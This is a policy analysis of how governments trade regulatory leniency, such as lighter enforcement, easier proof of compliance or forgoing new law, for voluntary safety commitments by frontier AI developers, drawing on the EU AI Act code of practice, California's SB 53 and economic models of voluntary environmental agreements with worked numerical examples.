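# Regulatory Leniency in Exchange for Voluntary Commitments by Frontier AI Developers

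## What is exchanged when a company signs a voluntary code

Companies that make voluntary commitments in exchange for regulatory leniency promise to follow certain safety practices. In return, a public authority enforces the law less strictly, accepts simpler proof of compliance, protects the companies from lawsuits, or refrains from making new law. Governments in Europe and the United States have offered or proposed such terms to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

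The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes measures providers can take to meet those duties. If providers sign it, the European Commission "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code", according to its *General FAQ*. Providers that do not sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. In its invitation to sign, the Commission describes the benefits as "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

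The company gives up little freedom in return. It may withdraw its signature at any time, and if it opts out of one chapter, it loses the easier treatment only for the duties that chapter covers. The Commission's enforcement powers make the offer attractive. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

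### Terms

Political scientists call the state's half of this trade forbearance. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, defines it as "the intentional and revocable nonenforcement of law" and distinguishes it from a government's inability to enforce. Holland was writing about politicians who withhold sanctions to win votes or collect rents. In AI policy, the unused power is often the power to legislate, so the term needs a broader definition: a public authority's choice not to use, or to use less, a power it has or could obtain.

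Holland's distinction between unwilling and unable governments still matters in this wider sense, though it is hard to draw. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its powers began. With a unit that small, the office would probably inspect some companies lightly whatever they signed, so part of the leniency it offers may not be a concession.

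A voluntary code is a written set of commitments that a company may sign or refuse to sign. Codes differ in how much the state is involved. Under self-regulation, companies or other private bodies adopt rules "amongst themselves and for themselves", according to a 2003 agreement between the EU institutions quoted in the *Penguin Companion to EU*. Under co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts other parties with attaining them, according to the same agreement as quoted by EDRi, a European digital-rights network. In practice, industry helps to write or run the rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them.

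The EU code is co-regulation because the AI Act sets the duties, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance, and the AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that six companies signed in September 2026, is much closer to self-regulation. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The main limit of such schemes, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they run, is that they formalise what willing companies already do and bind nobody else.

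A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Where the frontier begins depends on how a code or bill is worded. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that the commitments the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that wording excluded every model already on the market. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that US bills often rely instead on a high threshold for training. Such a threshold is easier to check but is a less direct measure of what a model can do.

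Many of the promises concern a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, all from around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

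### The forms of forbearance

A government can show leniency in at least nine ways. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, where a stronger form binds the state more firmly and takes a remedy away from more people. Strength differs from value to the company, since a developer may care far more about avoiding a new law than about any of the formal privileges lower in the table.

| Form | What the company is spared | Who bears the risk if the company breaks its promise |
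|---|---|---|
| No new law | A binding rule on the subject | The public, because the authority has no new rule to enforce until a legislature acts |
| Grace period | Penalties until a fixed date | People harmed before that date |
| Less frequent inspection | Staff time, document requests and tests of its models | The public, for as long as the breach goes unnoticed; the company remains liable |
| Easier proof of compliance | The work of building its own case that it meets the law | The authority, which may mistake paperwork for practice, and the public that relies on it |
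| Presumption of conformity: whoever follows a named standard has met the law unless the authority shows otherwise | The initial burden of proof | The authority, which has to gather the contrary evidence, and the public if it cannot |
| Reduced fines | Part of the penalty for a proven breach | The public, through weaker deterrence |
| Deemed compliance: meeting one set of rules counts as meeting another | Separate compliance with the other rules | The people whom those other rules protect, if nobody enforces the substitute |
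| Liability shield | Some or all lawsuits and damages | Injured people, who bear their own losses or must prove that the company has forfeited the shield |
| Preemption: federal law displaces state law | The state rules that the federal law displaces | Residents of those states, whose governments can no longer step in |

Reduced fines fit the order least well, since a large discount can be worth more than a presumption that the authority can easily rebut. The details of any one form can also shift the risk considerably. A liability shield is often a safe harbour, a provision that protects a company only while it meets stated conditions. An injured person can still sue if the protection lapses when the company breaks its commitments, but may have no case if the company only had to publish a policy, even if it ignored that policy.

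The state can usually change course easily under the arrangements in the upper rows. The US accord, for instance, mentions future "laws or regulations", which keeps a stricter regime possible. An agency that has been inspecting a company lightly can inspect it more often next month. But deemed compliance, liability shields and preemption generally rest on statute, so undoing them requires new legislation. The people who carry the risk also had no part in the bargain. A proposed White House policy framework, which AGORA catalogued in 2026, would preempt state AI laws, but it had not been enacted as of July.

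Some leniency also benefits companies that made no commitments. The EU's general duties applied from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them against any provider until 2 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes supervision during that year as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The only concession it made in exchange for signing was to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not implemented every measure immediately after signing. Preemption and the absence of new law are also weak rewards for signing, because a company can benefit from both even if only its rivals make commitments.

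### Free promises, rewarded promises and legal duties

The word "commitment" covers three arrangements with different legal effects. Readers can quickly tell them apart by asking what would happen if the company refused.

A developer that publishes a safety framework on its own initiative may gain in reputation, but its legal position and its treatment by authorities do not change. A provider that signs the EU code receives leniency in return, since it would have faced more questions and found it harder to prove compliance if it had refused.

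California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to draft and implement protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). The developer still writes much of the content, so the resulting document can look just like a voluntary framework, but the developer is legally required to write it and follow it.

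One company can hold all of these positions at once and try to move between them. OpenAI published a safety framework before any law required one. It later signed the EU code, and it has documented its protocols in the terms of California's act, *CIO Dive* reports. In August 2025, while California was still considering its law, OpenAI's chief of global affairs asked the governor to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements once it signed the EU code or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter, Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, argued that federal bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including tests that need classified or other sensitive information, and that duplicate rules burden American companies while Chinese ones ignore them. The point about testing capacity is reasonable, but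 the request went further, because a signature would have counted as compliance in California whatever the EU or the federal agency later found about the company's conduct.

### Building block or blocker

Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 White House commitments would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation of AI". The same question applies to every later exchange, and there are serious arguments for both possibilities.

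Under the building-block hypothesis, companies adopt safety practices through the exchange before the state could require them. In Wildeford's version of the argument, which is the fullest, regulators have to write rules for poorly studied harms, using new safeguards, and a bad rule can do lasting damage. American environmental review, for example, was meant to protect the environment but has held up clean-energy projects for years. A voluntary period lets companies find out what works. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal aviation rules. AI could follow the same path from company policy to shared commitment to law. Even before a legislature acts, a practice that becomes common in an industry can count in court as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

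Even if promises are useful, the state needs a reason to reward them with leniency. The Commission's reason is that signatories are open about their measures, so the AI Office needs to ask them fewer questions, whereas it knows less about how other providers comply. If that is right, leniency towards signatories also gives the Office's small staff more time for other providers.

According to the blocker hypothesis, the exchange prevents stronger rules. The best evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies restrained themselves voluntarily. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. This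 is a problem for AI policy because governments want many companies to sign voluntary codes, and wide participation may also reduce demand for legislation. However, the experiments measured support for regulation, and a drop in support does not always stop a law from passing.

Theoretical work supports a similar but more qualified warning. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies, activists and a regulator acting over time. When a regulator is present, the company regulates itself to forestall public rules. The possibility of self-regulation leads to delays but also saves administrative costs, so losing a public rule does not necessarily harm the public. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a review of this literature, adds that the savings may be smaller than the benefits of government regulation, and that they depend on the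 company making a genuine effort.

Companies do not always want less regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise standards across the industry, though an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought safety might be only part of its motive. The request does not fit well with a crude version of the blocker hypothesis, in which every promise is an attempt to resist regulation.

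The disagreement is about what the companies would have done, and what the state would have required, without the exchange. California shows how hard this is to settle from the order of events. Developers published voluntary frameworks and a law later made such frameworks compulsory, which suggests the commitments were a building block for regulation. But Newsom had vetoed a different safety bill, SB 1047, the year before the law, as O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) recounts. SB 1047 would have covered computing providers and auditors as well as developers. This history supports the blocker hypothesis if the companies' promises made the veto easier, but the later law looks more like progress if the promises had nothing to do with it.

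Evidence that signatories began testing models or delaying releases in ways they did not before, and did so more than comparable companies outside the code, would support the building-block view. If a code only records what its signatories were already doing, the state gets little in return for its leniency. Legislative drafts, votes and testimony can show whether lawmakers dropped a workable rule because a pledge existed, or whether they lacked the knowledge or the votes to pass one anyway. Changes in the baseline, the level of safety practice that a code or law requires at a given time, are also evidence. A baseline that rises as knowledge improves would support the building-block view, and one that stays the same while models become more capable would count against it. The AI Office has undertaken to review the EU code at least every two years, but it will invite signatories to sign the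 updated text, and they can decline.

Comparing signatories with other companies can mislead. The most careful companies may be the most likely to sign, because signing is least burdensome for them, so their better record would be weak evidence of the code's effect. If every frontier developer signs, there are no non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers then have to compare the same companies before and after signing, or study older industries where some firms joined a scheme and similar firms did not.

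## When the exchange should raise safety effort and when it should not

Economists have studied this trade mainly in pollution control. In their models, what a company weighs depends on what the government offers. If the government offers not to legislate, the company compares its promise with the law it might otherwise face. If a law already exists and the government offers to enforce it gently, the company compares the cost of keeping its promise with the risk of losing the gentle treatment. The White House accord is closer to the first case, and the EU code is closer to the second.

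### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm that negotiate over how much pollution the firm will cut. If the talks fail, the legislature may pass a law. Let m be the effort the law would require, p the chance that it passes, and C(x) the cost to the firm of effort x. Together, m and p make up the background threat, which is what the firm expects to face if it promises nothing. A firm that refuses to sign expects to pay p·C(m), so it will accept any voluntary effort v for which

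C(v) ≤ p·C(m).

Effort here means only measures the firm would not have taken anyway. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), which builds on this model, defines zero effort as the point where the firm has already taken every measure that pays for itself, so a promise to continue those measures counts as no effort.

Suppose that C(x) = x², that the law would require an effort of 10, and that it has a 0.3 chance of passing. The law would cost the firm 100, so the firm's expected cost if it refuses an agreement is 30, and it will accept a voluntary effort of up to √30, or about 5.5. A regulator who cares only about expected effort will accept anything above 0.3 × 10 = 3. Both sides therefore gain from any agreement between 3 and 5.5, even though the law would have required 10. Critics will call such an agreement weak if they compare it with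 the bill it displaced, while defenders who compare it with 3 will call it an improvement, so much of their disagreement is about how likely the bill was to pass.

With a 0.8 chance of a law, the firm accepts effort of up to 8.9 and the regulator insists on at least 8. Where they settle within this range depends on their bargaining power. Fleckinger and Glachant use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each weighted by that side's power. Effort is at the bottom of the range if the firm has all the power and at the top if the regulator does.

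| Chance of a law | Least the regulator accepts | Result with equal power | Most the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

In this example, the threat of legislation matters more than negotiating skill. The worst deal a regulator can get when the law is likely (8) is better than the best deal available when the law is unlikely (5.5). The working-paper version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), reaches the same general result. With a single firm, a mutually beneficial agreement always exists, and it generally becomes stricter as legislation becomes more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreement may even reach the socially best level of effort, but this is not guaranteed. This is why regulators are commonly advised to back voluntary schemes with a strong regulatory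 threat. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) reviews this literature.

The firm and the regulator can both gain from an agreement because the firm's costs rise faster than its effort. A guaranteed effort of 5 therefore costs the firm less than a 30% chance of having to make an effort of 10. If cost rose in proportion to effort, the firm would agree to an effort of at most 3 and the regulator would accept no less than 3, so neither would gain from signing.

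How the benefits grow with effort also matters. Fleckinger and Glachant assume that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before, so the regulator also prefers a guaranteed moderate effort to a gamble. That assumption may be wrong for some AI risks. If security measures below an effort of 8 would not stop a capable thief from stealing a model, an agreement at 5.5 does nothing to prevent the theft, and a 30% chance of a law requiring 10 is better.

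A regulator may also accept too little because pursuing a law means gathering evidence, persuading legislators and neglecting other projects. If avoiding this work is worth as much to the regulator as 1.5 units of safety effort, it will accept a promise of only 1.5 units. An agreement between 1.5 and 3 then suits both parties but produces less safety effort, on average, than trying to pass the law would have.

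### When the promise weakens the threat

Segerson and Miceli treat the chance of a law as fixed, but experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voluntary programmes can lower it. Companies can take advantage of this by starting such programmes before anyone asks them to.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this kind of early action. In the model, entering politics is costly for consumers, and firms can keep them out by restraining themselves voluntarily, which leaves consumers with less to gain from a political fight. The paper also found that US firms cut toxic releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, had grown.

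To continue the earlier example, suppose citizens value each unit of effort at 1 and a campaign would give the law a 0.3 chance of passing. If the firm does nothing, the campaign is worth 3 to citizens on average. If campaigning costs them 1.5, the firm can prevent it by supplying 5 units of effort in advance, because the law would then add only 5 more and the campaign would be worth only 1.5. This costs the firm 25, less than the 30 it would expect to pay if citizens campaigned. If the campaign costs 2.5, about 1.7 units are enough. If it costs more than 3, citizens will never campaign, so the firm has no reason to supply any effort in advance.

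The firm's early action never leaves the citizens in this example worse off, because they save the cost of a campaign, but it can reduce safety effort. When campaigning costs 2.5, the firm supplies 1.7 units of effort, whereas a campaign would have produced 3 on average. Anyone who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign loses from the exchange. How much early restraint the public gets therefore depends on the cost of organising, which may be high for AI because few people can easily judge technical questions about the models.

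Fleckinger and Glachant consider a regulator who can make a law more likely by working harder for it. If a firm has already made some effort, the law would achieve less, so the regulator works less hard and the law becomes less likely. This can be good or bad, depending on whether the regulator goes straight to the legislature or first tries to negotiate an agreement.

Suppose it costs the regulator 16.7p² to give the law a probability p of passing. If the firm has made no effort beforehand, the regulator's best choice is p = 0.3, at a cost of 1.5. If the firm first makes 2 units of effort voluntarily, the law would add only 8 units, and the regulator's best choice falls to p = 0.24.

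- If the regulator goes straight to the legislature, its expected result after costs rises from 1.5 to about 3, because the public keeps the 2 units even if the law fails. The firm's expected cost falls from 30 to about 27, so both sides gain.
- If the regulator negotiates an agreement first, the most the firm will accept falls from 5.5 to 5.2. A regulator with strong bargaining power, who would have obtained the maximum, now gets less.

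A firm facing a weak negotiator has no reason to make the early effort, because it already expects a lenient agreement. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that unilateral promises and negotiated agreements do not combine well. They find that a weak regulator would do better if it were forbidden to negotiate. In the example, such a regulator would get about 3 from the firm's early effort and the chance of a law, but only 1.5 from an agreement. A strong regulator would do better with the agreement, which would give it 5.2.

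These results matter for AI because several developers published safety frameworks before the EU negotiated its code. But the results depend on how the regulator influences legislation. Fleckinger and Glachant find that the firm's early effort makes no difference to welfare if the regulator can change only how strict the law is, not whether it passes.

So far a signed agreement has removed the threat of a law entirely. In practice an agency can promise not to propose a law, but it usually cannot stop the legislature from passing one. If signing reduces the chance of a law only from p to p′, the signatory pays for its voluntary effort and may still face the law later. It accepts if

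C(v) ≤ C(m)·(p − p′)/(1 − p′).

When signing reduces the chance of legislation from 0.3 to 0.1, the most the firm will accept is 4.7. If signing has no effect on that chance, the firm will accept nothing. On this account, a company accepts commitments only to the extent that signing reduces the threat of legislation, so a code that left the threat unchanged would have to attract signatories in some other way.

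The reduced threat also affects the next negotiation. Suppose the parties split the first bargain equally, at 4.3, and the chance of a law is still 0.1 when the code comes up for renewal. The firm will then accept no more than 3.2. Unless an accident, a broken promise or a new legislature makes a law more likely again, the baseline is likely to fall at renewal even if the first agreement was good.

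### Promises that the regulator cannot enforce

Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) therefore models a regulator whose only response to a broken promise is to ask the legislature for the law that the agreement replaced. The legislature will pass the law, but the firm's lobbying weakens it. The firm keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted cost of the later law plus the lobbying.

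Suppose the cost of effort is quadratic. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the key legislator gives to public welfare as opposed to campaign contributions. Let δ be the firm's discount factor, the value it places today on one dollar in the next period. If the ideal effort is 10, the law that results from lobbying requires 10λ, while the most demanding promise the firm will keep is 10√(δλ). The promise can therefore be stricter than the law whenever δ is greater than λ.

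With a legislator easily swayed by contributions (λ = 0.3) and a patient firm (δ = 0.9), the law requires a safety effort of 3 and the firm will keep a promise of 5.2. A very impatient firm (δ = 0.2) facing the same legislator will keep a promise of only 2.4, so the weak law is better. When the legislator is hard to sway (λ = 0.95), the law requires 9.5 and even the patient firm will keep a promise of only about 9.2. An easily swayed legislator makes voluntary agreements more attractive but also weakens the punishment for breaking them.

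In Glachant's model, a firm gains from signing any agreement, even one it never intends to keep, because breaking it only brings the law it would otherwise have faced sooner. An impatient firm will sign the strictest text as readily as a patient one, so a regulator who does not know how patient a firm is cannot tell from its signature. Wide participation in an unenforceable pledge is therefore poor evidence that its signatories will change what they do.

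### Leniency that a company can lose

Where a law already exists, the government can offer lighter enforcement and withdraw it from companies that cheat. Not every programme makes this offer. One US Environmental Protection Agency programme offered participants no relief from normal enforcement (Innes and Sam, 2008), while the agency's later Performance Track offered less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

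Suppose that keeping the promise costs a company c in each period and that lenient treatment is worth L. If the company cheats, the authority catches it with probability q and withdraws the leniency for good. Count the ordinary regime as worth zero. A company that always keeps its promise gains L − c per period, which is worth (L − c)/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating for one period saves c, but it puts that future at risk from the next period onwards, with probability q. The company keeps its promise if

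c ≤ qδ(L − c)/(1 − δ).

Solving for c gives the greatest cost it will bear:

c ≤ L·qδ/(1 − δ + qδ).

With δ = 0.9, the company will bear a cost of up to 0.64L if the chance of detection is 0.2, but only up to 0.31L if the chance is 0.05. The maximum is lower still if the punishment is shorter or the company is less patient.

| Company and punishment | Greatest cost it will bear if q = 0.05 | Greatest cost if q = 0.2 |
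|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 0.9), permanent loss of leniency | 0.31L | 0.64L |
| Patient, loss for five periods | 0.16L | 0.42L |
| Patient, loss for one period | 0.04L | 0.15L |
| Impatient (δ = 0.5), permanent loss | 0.05L | 0.17L |

A company will never spend more on its promise than the leniency is worth. If signing the EU code saved a developer €10 million a year in legal work and staff time, the threat of losing that saving could support at most €6.4 million a year of extra safety work at the higher detection rate. That might pay for documentation and some testing, but it probably would not persuade the developer to delay a profitable model.

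The value of leniency also depends on how the authority treats non-signatories. If the AI Office's small staff leads it to inspect them lightly too, L is small. Treating non-signatories more strictly would make the voluntary regime more effective, even if nothing changed for signatories.

Mistaken punishment also weakens the incentive. Suppose the authority catches 20% of cheats but also punishes 5% of honest companies in each period. Honesty is then less valuable, and the highest cost a patient company will bear falls from 0.64L to 0.48L.

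### Cooperation, records and escalation

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) explains why the authority might want to offer leniency. Scholz had investigated two California pollution cases. In one, a firm and an agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, and at lower cost. In the other, legal battles delayed the work, and the firm installed the smallest device the law allowed. Scholz used these cases to build an illustrative table of what each side gets.

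| | Agency cooperates | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies willingly | 100 tons less pollution; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons; firm pays $3 million |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, whatever the other side does, the firm saves money by evading and the agency gets more abatement by being strict. They end up at 75 tons and $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

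Repeated encounters can solve the problem if the agency plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the firm's previous move. With these figures, a firm does better by cooperating if it values the next round more than 0.5 times as much as the present one. Scholz estimated that an average industrial company, with a 20% cost of capital, would value it 0.8 times as much.

How patient a firm must be to cooperate depends on the terms. In another of Scholz's examples, a firm has to value the next round at least 0.67 times as much as the current one. If the agency lets cooperative firms use methods that are 10% cheaper, the figure drops to 0.23. If better monitoring makes cooperation slightly more expensive for honest firms without catching more evasion, the figure rises to 0.92. The EU code's flexibility over how a provider meets its duties could therefore do more to secure cooperation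 than its lighter paperwork, as long as the cheaper methods work.

Slow detection makes firms less likely to cooperate. If the agency needs two years to learn what a firm did, Scholz's 0.8 becomes 0.64. By the same arithmetic, four years would reduce it to 0.41, which is too low for cooperation in the California example. An AI developer that expects to release several models before anyone discovers a breach has a similarly weak reason to comply.

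In Winston Harrington's 1988 model, the regulator considers a longer history of each firm's compliance. The model explains a puzzle described in *Regulatory dealing*: firms complied much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance. Harrington's regulator sorts firms into two groups by their records, and it inspects the strict group more often and fines its violations more heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and it can return by complying.

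For example, suppose compliance costs 10 per period. In the strict group, the authority inspects half the time and fines violators 15, so the expected fine is 7.5. The fine alone would not make a firm comply. But the authority also returns a firm to the lenient group if an inspection finds it in compliance. There, the authority inspects 10% of the time and imposes no fine. With δ = 0.9, the chance of return is worth about 7 to the firm. The total incentive of about 14.5 exceeds the cost of compliance, so the firm complies.

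In the same example, the firm violates again once it returns to the lenient group, because a violation there adds only about 1.4 to its expected future losses. Over time it complies in about one period in six. Sorting firms by record can produce more compliance than the fines alone would, but the lenient group still needs enough inspection to make compliance worthwhile.

Later studies give some reason to doubt that Harrington's scheme would work well. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the result may not hold if firms differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory and found that participants changed their behaviour less sharply than it predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different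 explanation for the agency's tolerance, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator could do the same, for instance by accepting late paperwork from a developer that fixes a serious security flaw quickly.

Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid of 1992 turns tit for tat into a sequence of sanctions. The regulator begins with persuasion at the base. If that fails, it moves to warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. It returns to milder measures when the firm cooperates. Most cases should end near the base because firms know the regulator can escalate.

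The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid make the threat believable, because a regulator whose only sanction is to close a company will rarely use it, and companies will know this. In the leniency model, an authority that detects 20% of breaches but acts on only a quarter of those it finds has an effective q of 0.05, which halves the cost a patient company will bear. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act include intermediate sanctions, whereas the White House accord offers little between public criticism and a new law.

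### Capture, free riding, competition and hidden effort

Critics object that regulators may come to serve the companies they supervise. Scholz's table shows that a little political support can be enough to cause this. If the agency values the support it gains by cooperating with firms as much as 26 tons of abatement, it will cooperate whatever they do, and the firms will evade every time. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, raises a related concern that governments may turn to weak voluntary programmes because political opposition blocks stronger measures.

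*Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* gives a more optimistic answer. In its model, environmental and industry lobbies influence the legislature, and therefore the threat of legislation, but the regulator and the firm still reach an agreement that improves welfare. However, the model assumes that the regulator wants to maximise welfare, which the capture objection denies. Ayres and Braithwaite address the objection more directly by proposing to give public-interest groups the regulator's information, a seat in the negotiations and the power to take action against violators when the regulator will not. For AI, these groups would need access to confidential test results and the expertise to interpret them.

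When one law threatens a whole industry, every company benefits if the others' promises prevent the law, so each would like to free ride on its rivals' efforts. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely, but Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, argue that some firms will still have a reason to take part.

Suppose six firms face a 0.3 chance of a law requiring 10 units of effort from each, and the government will hold off if together they supply 18 units. Four firms can supply 4.5 units each at a cost of about 20, which is less than the expected cost of 30 that each faces without an agreement. If one of the four left, the other three would have to supply 6 units each at a cost of 36, so they would give up and all six would face the threat of the law again. None of the four wants to leave, so the agreement survives even though the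 other two firms contribute nothing. With AI that may not be good enough, because a single careless developer could cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

Requiring every company to sign lets the most reluctant one limit what a code can demand. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the firm with the most aggressive stance on environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If most developers think a law has a 0.3 chance of passing and would accept 5.5, but one puts the chance at 0.1, a code that needs everyone's signature cannot demand more than 3.2. A government can avoid this by letting the reluctant company refuse and supervising it more closely, if it has the staff.

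Competition also raises the cost of keeping a promise. A developer might be willing to spend 0.4L on extra testing, but if the delay also lost it customers worth 0.3L, the total cost of 0.7L would exceed the 0.64L that leniency can support. It might keep the promise if its rivals did the same, since nobody would then lose customers by waiting. Companies that expect the race to be decided soon have even less incentive to keep their promises, because they care little about good relations with a regulator in later years. A binding rule for all companies would reduce the competitive cost, which may be one reason some developers ask for regulation.

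The remaining objection is that outsiders may not see the effort. They can check whether a developer has published a safety framework more easily than whether its staff looked hard for dangerous capabilities, so a company can do the visible work and neglect the rest. The authority could impose harsher penalties on the few cheats it catches, but Scholz warns that permanent exclusion gives them no reason to improve afterwards. How the authority treats the worst firms may also affect whether most others comply. Scholz cites Chester Bowles's estimate, based on wartime price control in the United States, that about 20% of firms comply with any rule, 5% never do, and 75% comply if the threat to punish that 5% is convincing.

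The other answer is to inspect more, but this partly defeats the purpose of the exchange, because freedom from close supervision is part of what the company receives. In the leniency model, raising the chance of detection from 0.05 to 0.2 roughly doubles the cost a patient company will bear, so the extra inspections are worthwhile unless they remove more than about half the value of the leniency.

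## How the EU Code of Practice eases compliance for signatories

The EU code's legal value comes from a few sentences in the AI Act, which give signatories less than many summaries suggest. Those sentences concern the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. These providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

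### What the Act lets a provider rely on

The main concession is in Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, which let providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that they meet their duties "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor such a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

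The AI Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act from 27 July 2026, did not change either provision. Its list of changes, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes none to Articles 51 through 55.

Under the AI Act's original text, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, jointly assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. In the current text of *Article 56*, the Commission makes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The AI Office is part of the Commission, so in practice member states now advise on a decision they used to share. The Commission must publish its assessment and regularly evaluate whether the participants are achieving the code's objectives.

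The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has voted on it. Under the original paragraph, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the Commission could use such an act to give a code "a general validity within the Union". This would have given the code its firmest legal status. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code. Presumably a published finding that a code is adequate now counts as approval, but no provision confirms this.

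Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies and others, under the threat that the Commission could set common rules itself. Article 56 allowed this if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The threat was limited because these rules would only have specified how to meet Articles 53 and 55, leaving companies with the same duties but less say over the details. The code was due by 2 May 2025 and was published on 10 July, early enough to make common rules unnecessary.

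The Commission may still be able to use this power. The August 2025 date clearly applies to the first condition, a missing code, but less clearly to the second, an inadequate code. If the Commission decided in 2027 that the code no longer covered the risks of newer models, it could argue that the second condition was met. That would matter when the code is renewed, since signatories can decline a stricter text.

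The remaining benefit is in Article 101, on fines. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to take into account a provider's commitments in a code when setting the amount of a fine. It does not specify a discount, or even whether the commitments should lower the fine or raise it. A signatory that made an honest attempt to follow the code could expect a lower fine, while one that ignored a commitment it had signed might be fined more.

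This provision has modest value even on a favourable reading. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If the Commission would normally impose €200 million and the company's commitments reduce that by a tenth, the company would save €20 million on the fine. If the chance of such a fine is one in fifty each year, the provision is worth about €400,000 a year, probably less than the company spends on documenting its compliance.

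### Why signing does not create a presumption of conformity

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act allow providers to rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. Lawyers and commentators often call this a presumption of conformity, but both articles attach that presumption only to harmonised standards. Compliance with a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" as far as the standard covers their duties. Article 40, which sets out the general rule on presumptions, also refers to standards and does not mention codes.

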